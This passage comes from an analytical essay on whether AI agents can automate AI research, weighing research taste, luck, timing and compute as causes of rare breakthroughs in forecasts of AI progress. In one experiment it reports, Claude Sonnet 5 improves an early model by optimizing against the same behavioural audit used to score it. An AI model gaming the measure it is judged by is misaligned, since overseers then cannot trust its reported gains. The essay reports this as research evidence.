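The agents didn't fail for lack of initial ideas either, since both original authors said that the agents' candidate hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. But the agents dropped the most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests, and neither agent changed direction fundamentally after the first ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats to their claims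 instead of designing better experiments.

This supports premise 3, because the agents lacked something that good research needs. But it doesn't support the sceptic's explanation that AI systems lack an ability few researchers have. Many competent doctoral students would have tested a promising idea properly and used the available budget. Both agents also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and keeping to it requires no rare ability. If such ordinary failings are the main obstacle, we can infer little about how long it will last from how rarely people have great ideas.

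Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had also already answered the question in their own way, and they knew that an AI system had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and found nearly all the same failings. They haven't yet tested newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.

Chen and colleagues also used Opus 4.8, so the difference in outcomes can't be due to the underlying model. The agents succeeded when they could score a method within an hour or so and failed when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The standards also differed, since Chen and colleagues compared the best of many attempts with ideas that people could not revise, while Kirgis and colleagues judged a single paper against those accepted at a leading conference.

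AI reviewers might one day provide the missing score for open-ended research. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and its criticisms largely matched those of the human experts. But the tool was never given a good paper, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it recognised bad papers or rejected everything.

### Gains in frontier training

The result most relevant to AI timelines would be an idea from an AI system that made training leading models much more efficient. None of the results above is an example.

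A smaller gain came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in May 2025. It uses language models to generate changes to a collection of computer programs. An automatic evaluator runs each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, while a method from 1969 needed 49. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one of the core calculations in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

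That gain was valuable as well as correct, because training a leading model is expensive. But people chose the calculation, and success was easy to measure. A 1% saving is also a compute-equivalent gain of only about 1.01, so it would take about 130 such gains, multiplied together, to match the factor of 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to the Chinchilla rebalancing.

In a second experiment, closer to the training of a leading model, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set raised Opus 4.8's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. It contained about 2,400 examples, while published training recipes for open models use hundreds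 of times as many. But Sonnet 5 had optimized for the same audit and addressed only ten kinds of failure. The experiment also concerned the model's behaviour rather than the compute it needs to reach a given level of capability.

Secrecy makes it hard to know whether larger gains exist. Leading companies rarely publish their training methods, and one that had found a way to halve its training costs would have a strong commercial reason to keep it private. The lack of published examples is therefore only weak evidence that no such gains exist. Companies also have a reason to advertise AI's contribution without giving details. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model called Luna and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models. Sol could also have saved those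 weeks by writing code and running experiments faster, without contributing any new idea.

To show that an AI system had originated a large gain, a company would need to identify the method and publish a record of who or what proposed it. It would also need to report how much compute training takes with and without the method, ideally at more than one scale.

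## What each explanation implies for forecasts

Rejecting the inference from heavy-tailed research value to heavy-tailed cognitive difficulty doesn't by itself give a forecaster reason to expect fast progress. If luck, timing or access to compute explains why a few ideas matter so much, AI systems don't need rare ability to have such ideas. But a laboratory with a million AI researchers could still run out of computing power or have to wait for better hardware. How much the extra researchers would help depends on which explanation is right.

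### Ten times as much labour

Suppose first that premise 2 is true, that AI systems lack the rare ability, and that 20% of a project's time goes to work that only people with this ability can do. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the whole project goes 3.6 times as fast, which is below the fivefold limit worked out earlier.

That limit lasts only until some AI system acquires the ability. People can't copy a rare talent, but a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, says that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI. If there are 50 such researchers, 5,000 copies of an equally able AI system would outnumber them a hundred to one. The ability explanation therefore implies modest gains at first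 and possibly a sudden jump later, but it gives no indication of when the jump would come.

Davidson's remark is an impression rather than a count, and it doesn't explain why the number is so small. Perhaps few people have the talent, or perhaps few get to decide how a laboratory uses its largest training runs. In the second case, thousands of equally able AI systems would add candidates to make those decisions without adding any large training runs.

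If luck is the main cause, extra labour helps by producing more attempts. With a Pareto tail of exponent 2, testing ten times as many ideas makes the best find √10, or about 3.2, times as valuable. But if compute for experiments is fixed, more proposals help only a laboratory that can tell good ones from bad ones, even if anybody could have thought of them. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute to test 100 ideas a year, and AI systems raise the number of proposals from 100 to 1,000. If the laboratory chooses which 100 to test at random, its best find will be no better than before. If it could choose perfectly, it would test the best of the 1,000 and get the full 3.2-fold gain. An imperfect selection method that makes each tested idea three times as likely to be a great success has the same effect as tripling the number of tests, which makes the best find √3, or about 1.7, times as valuable.

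If timing is the main cause, valuable ideas appear soon after the necessary knowledge, tools and hardware exist. Extra labour shortens the wait between an idea becoming possible and somebody having it. Suppose breakthroughs come four years apart, with three years spent on prerequisites such as faster chips and one on the search. Ten times as many searchers might cut the search to about five weeks. Breakthroughs would then come 3.1 years apart, so progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast. The gain would be larger if the prerequisites were themselves ideas that AI could supply sooner, or if few people had been searching. It would be tiny if several teams were already trying to find the same idea.

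If access is the main cause, whoever can afford to test ideas at scale will find the best ones, and a tenfold increase in labour changes nothing by itself. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that builds training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer that automating research effort alone would not lead to enormous progress. Davidson, who takes the possibility of very rapid self-improvement seriously, agreed that limited compute was "the strongest objection" to it.

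However, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that better methods reduce the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. It estimates that the efficiency of training and running language models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the same chips could run four times as many experiments of a given kind after a year. This helps less with scale-dependent improvements, which a laboratory can recognise only in large training runs, because companies tend to use greater efficiency to train larger models.

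| Main cause of the concentration | Assumption in the example | Gain from ten times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that AI lacks | 20% of the work needs it | Research 3.6 times as fast |
| Luck, with compute to test every idea | Pareto tail, exponent 2 | Best find 3.2 times as valuable |
| Luck, with no compute for extra tests | Pareto tail, exponent 2 | Best find 1 to 3.2 times as valuable, depending on selection |
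| Timing | Prerequisites take three years in every four | Research 1.3 times as fast |
| Access | Experiment compute is fixed and fully used | None until tests get cheaper or compute grows |

The inputs are invented and the gains are in different units, so readers can't use the table to rank the explanations. It does show that a forecaster who attributes the concentration to timing or access could expect slower progress than one who accepts premise 2.

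### Research taste as a number

Since the value of extra proposals depends on selection, a forecast of automated research needs some estimate of how well AI systems will select among them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) includes one. In the model, research effort equals research taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which is the rate at which a company can run experiments. Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute. Doubling taste has the same effect as doubling throughput, so better taste can make up for a shortage of chips.

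In the model, a researcher with median taste scores 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, scores 3.7. The model assumes that each additional standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The evidence for this assumption is a survey of 12 people, whose answers suggest that the multiplier is roughly constant between the median and the top.

Twelve answers are a very small sample, but the career data provide a rough check. Sinatra and colleagues' estimate of the variance of log *Q* implies that a physicist at the 99.9th percentile has about 4.1 times the median *Q*, and the later estimate by Janosov and colleagues implies 6.8 times. *Q* includes reputation and resources as well as taste, so it should vary more than taste alone. A ratio of 3.7 is therefore plausible for people.

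The model's curve also makes taste much less concentrated than research value. The top tenth of researchers have about a fifth of the total taste, while the top tenth of papers in a typical field get about 44% of the citations. A forecaster who uses the model therefore assumes that most of the concentration in research value comes from something other than differences in taste.

The curve becomes more doubtful the further it extends beyond the human range. An AI system nine standard deviations above the median would score 3.7 cubed, or about 50. (Placing the 99.9th percentile more exactly, at 3.1 standard deviations, gives about 45.) In a normal distribution, only about one person in 10¹⁹ would be that far above the median, so nobody has ever met such a researcher, and a survey about colleagues can't measure what one could do. The model includes an upper limit on taste, which slows the growth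 at very high levels, but the value of that limit is also a guess.

Choosing ideas well isn't always enough for a 50-fold advantage. In the earlier example of a researcher who can test one idea out of 20, perfect foresight was worth about 16 times as much as a random pick, and only about three times as much as a forecast with a correlation of 0.6. To do 50 times as well as a median researcher, a system would also need to think of better ideas or learn more from each experiment. Taste may also depend on throughput, if good judgement comes from seeing recent experimental results and goes out of date as the field moves on, although the model treats the two as separate factors.

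How a company combines its researchers' taste matters even more for the sceptic's argument. The model averages taste over everybody who is still doing research, with AI systems replacing the people they surpass. In a company of 1,000 researchers, the one with a score of 3.7 contributes less than 0.4% of the total. If that person sets the direction for everyone else, the average greatly understates their importance. With averaging, AI systems begin to raise a company's taste as soon as they surpass its worst researchers, but if the best researcher's judgement decides everything, AI doesn't raise it until it surpasses that person, which could be years later.

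### A forecast without a separate term for taste

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) predicts fast progress using eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa's model doesn't separate research taste from engineering. He thinks of the early stages of taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and he leaves out superhuman taste.

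If AI can do a fraction *f* of research tasks, people do only the rest, and research output is proportional to (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ, where *L* is human labour and *C* is compute. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. But extra labour has steeply diminishing returns. Kwa's ranges imply that α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so this raises output by a factor of only 1.6 to 5.

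The model's median date for 99% automation is nevertheless in 2032, and it predicts that research output will grow 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. Much of that growth comes from compute, which Kwa assumes will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. METR notes that compute growth affects output more than labour growth does. The forecast is therefore compatible with the access explanation, but it gives little evidence of what AI labour could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

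The formula also assumes that people can move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If premise 2 is true and having exceptional ideas is among the last tasks that AI can't do, most people won't be able to make that move. Suppose ten people in a company of 1,000 can have such ideas, and they already spend half their time on them. Automating everything else can at most double the labour that goes into exceptional ideas, whereas the formula implies a 100-fold increase. The model leaves out premise 2, so its result isn't evidence against that premise.

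Kwa believes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. A sceptic can reply that the need for exceptional ideas is such a wall. The agreement between the two models is weaker support than it might seem, because Kwa based his on the other one, spent about 15 hours on it and describes its parameters as educated guesses. He doubts anyone could test the model on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

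### The Tastularity

The same heavy tail that leads sceptics to expect slow progress leads others to expect explosive progress. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, posted in an online discussion of automated research, notes that the very best researchers seem to have perhaps ten times the taste of a researcher at the 90th percentile, even though their brains are almost the same size and they have similar genes and amounts of experience. It argues that if such small differences in the brain produce such large differences in taste, human brains are probably nowhere near the limit of taste.

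The next step in the argument is that a population trillions of times larger than ours would probably contain people whose brains looked much like those of today's best scientists but who had ten or more times their taste. AI developers can also vary size, experience and design far more than human biology does, so the best achievable machine should have even better taste. Suppose AI researchers used their taste to double the taste of their successors, and those successors managed the next doubling in less time. The result would be a "Tastularity", in which the doublings come faster and faster until conditions change.

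The AI Futures Project's model contains a version of this process, called a taste-only singularity. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies taste by 2^*m*, but it also makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^β because researchers have already found the easier improvements. With everything else fixed, each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − *m*) times as long as the last. If *m* is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. If *m* is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each takes 15% longer, and progress gradually slows.

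With one modeller's parameters, the chance of a taste-only singularity is 38%. In the median simulation, it takes five years to get from an AI system that can replace all of a company's coders to superintelligence. His own median estimate is two years, partly because he also expects AI to speed up chip production and to shift towards research that needs less compute.

Even if *m* exceeds β, progress can't become infinitely fast while every new system takes months to train. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that infinitely fast progress requires the length of each feedback cycle to approach zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential if cycles didn't become that short, and that would be more than enough to shorten timelines.

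A reply to the Tastularity argument, apparently by Ryan Greenblatt, accepts that taste could strengthen the feedback in AI progress, because it is another way to get more research from the same amount of AI computation. Greenblatt roughly estimates that effective research labour might grow with algorithmic improvement raised to the power of 1.3, instead of in direct proportion to it. A tenfold improvement would then multiply labour by about 20 instead of ten. He thinks training AI systems to have very good taste may be somewhat tricky but not especially hard, since a developer can train them to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, which nobody could do with a person. But he has no strong view on how large the effect would be. Results from the trained forecasters described earlier suggest that this kind of training works for ordinary benchmark comparisons.

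Both the argument and the reply treat differences between researchers as differences in taste. The tenfold gap is an impression, and it is much larger than the gap in the AI Futures Project's curve, where a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has only about 2.2 times the taste of one at the 90th. If people judge taste by past successes, some of the gap may come from luck or resources. In the lottery field described earlier, where everyone is equally able, a population trillions of times larger would include extremely successful researchers with ordinary brains. Copying those brains would give no advantage, because the researchers succeeded by luck. To the extent that the gap comes from access to equipment, an AI system would need that equipment to match the most successful researchers.

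The Tastularity argument therefore depends on a premise very close to premise 2, and differs from the sceptic's argument mainly over premise 3. The sceptic thinks machines will struggle with an ability that is rare among people. On the Tastularity argument, the ability must be easy to exceed because so little in the brain separates people who have it from those who don't. Neither conclusion follows from the distribution, since a small difference can be very hard to reproduce if nobody knows what it is.

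Shockley's model, which multiplies eight factors to get a person's output, makes the optimistic version more plausible because it allows large differences between people without anyone having a special gift. A machine twice as good as the best person on all eight factors would have 256 times their output. But if it were only a hundredth as good on one factor and twice as good on the other seven, it would have about 1.3 times their output. How far AI systems' taste can improve therefore depends on whether they get better at every part of it.

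### Whether small improvements are enough

According to Premise 4, AI research can't speed up much without exceptional ideas. The strongest reason to doubt this is that small improvements compound. Twenty-three non-overlapping improvements of 5% each would triple training efficiency. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to the estimate that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses in its calculations.

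Gundlach and colleagues attribute nearly all of the past gain in efficiency to two large changes. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of their work, puts the combined effect of the small methods they tested at less than tenfold. Spread over a decade, a tenfold gain is about 26% a year. To triple efficiency every year through small improvements alone, researchers would have to find them about five times as fast. That is a large speed-up, but AI systems that test ideas day and night might manage it if enough improvements remain and there is enough compute to test them.

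One experiment suggests that current AI agents soon run out of improvements they can find. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Interviews with human contributors suggest that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but after a few thousand dollars the agents found almost nothing more. These results come from a single run, and people had already spent a long time looking for easy improvements to NanoGPT. Still, they are direct evidence against assuming that enough AI labour will produce a steady flow of small gains.

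AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the compute. Making one of them infinitely efficient only halves the total. Some parts also have limited room to improve, since a calculation that already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can get at most twice as fast. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates, then slows once the parts that AI can't improve use most of the compute. They think it plausible that agents will make measurable gains while remaining less effective at major breakthroughs, although a system looking for small gains might also find a large one.

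The answer also depends on how large a speed-up counts as "much". Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. They measure AI systems by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Doubling training efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. If each extra point makes AI research 15% more productive, those points almost double its productivity, which is roughly enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take the same time. With a larger effect per point, each doubling would take less time than the last.

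They estimate that the actual effect has been no more than about 9% per index point. They assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear benefit, and the index rose by 16 points between that model and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported getting four times as much done with Claude, and the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. But the effect per point seems to be rising, so the average may understate its current value.

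On these numbers, AI research isn't accelerating by itself yet. That doesn't establish premise 4, because a one-off doubling of research speed would make any given milestone arrive much sooner without meeting the 15% condition. So an optimist can argue for shorter timelines without assuming an intelligence explosion.

Scale-dependent improvements are the biggest obstacle to replacing compute with ideas, however large the ideas are. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* again to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases. If compute rises to 1,000 as well, capability reaches 1,000,000.

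In such a world, a company could automate every part of research, including the exceptional ideas, and still have to wait for chips. Progress would be slow even though premises 2 and 3 were both false. When the chips arrived, the enormous gain would look like the result of a brilliant new idea, though researchers might have had the idea years before.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why this might not happen. Researchers may have found methods that favour large training runs because companies kept building larger ones, leaving researchers little reason to look for other methods. AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as many academic laboratories do now. Results from Gundlach and colleagues give some evidence that such methods exist, since they imply that pre-training became about 1.5 times as efficient each year even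 at small scale, compared with 2.5 times at the largest scale. But compute grew rapidly throughout the period they studied, so these results don't show how far researchers would get if it stayed fixed.
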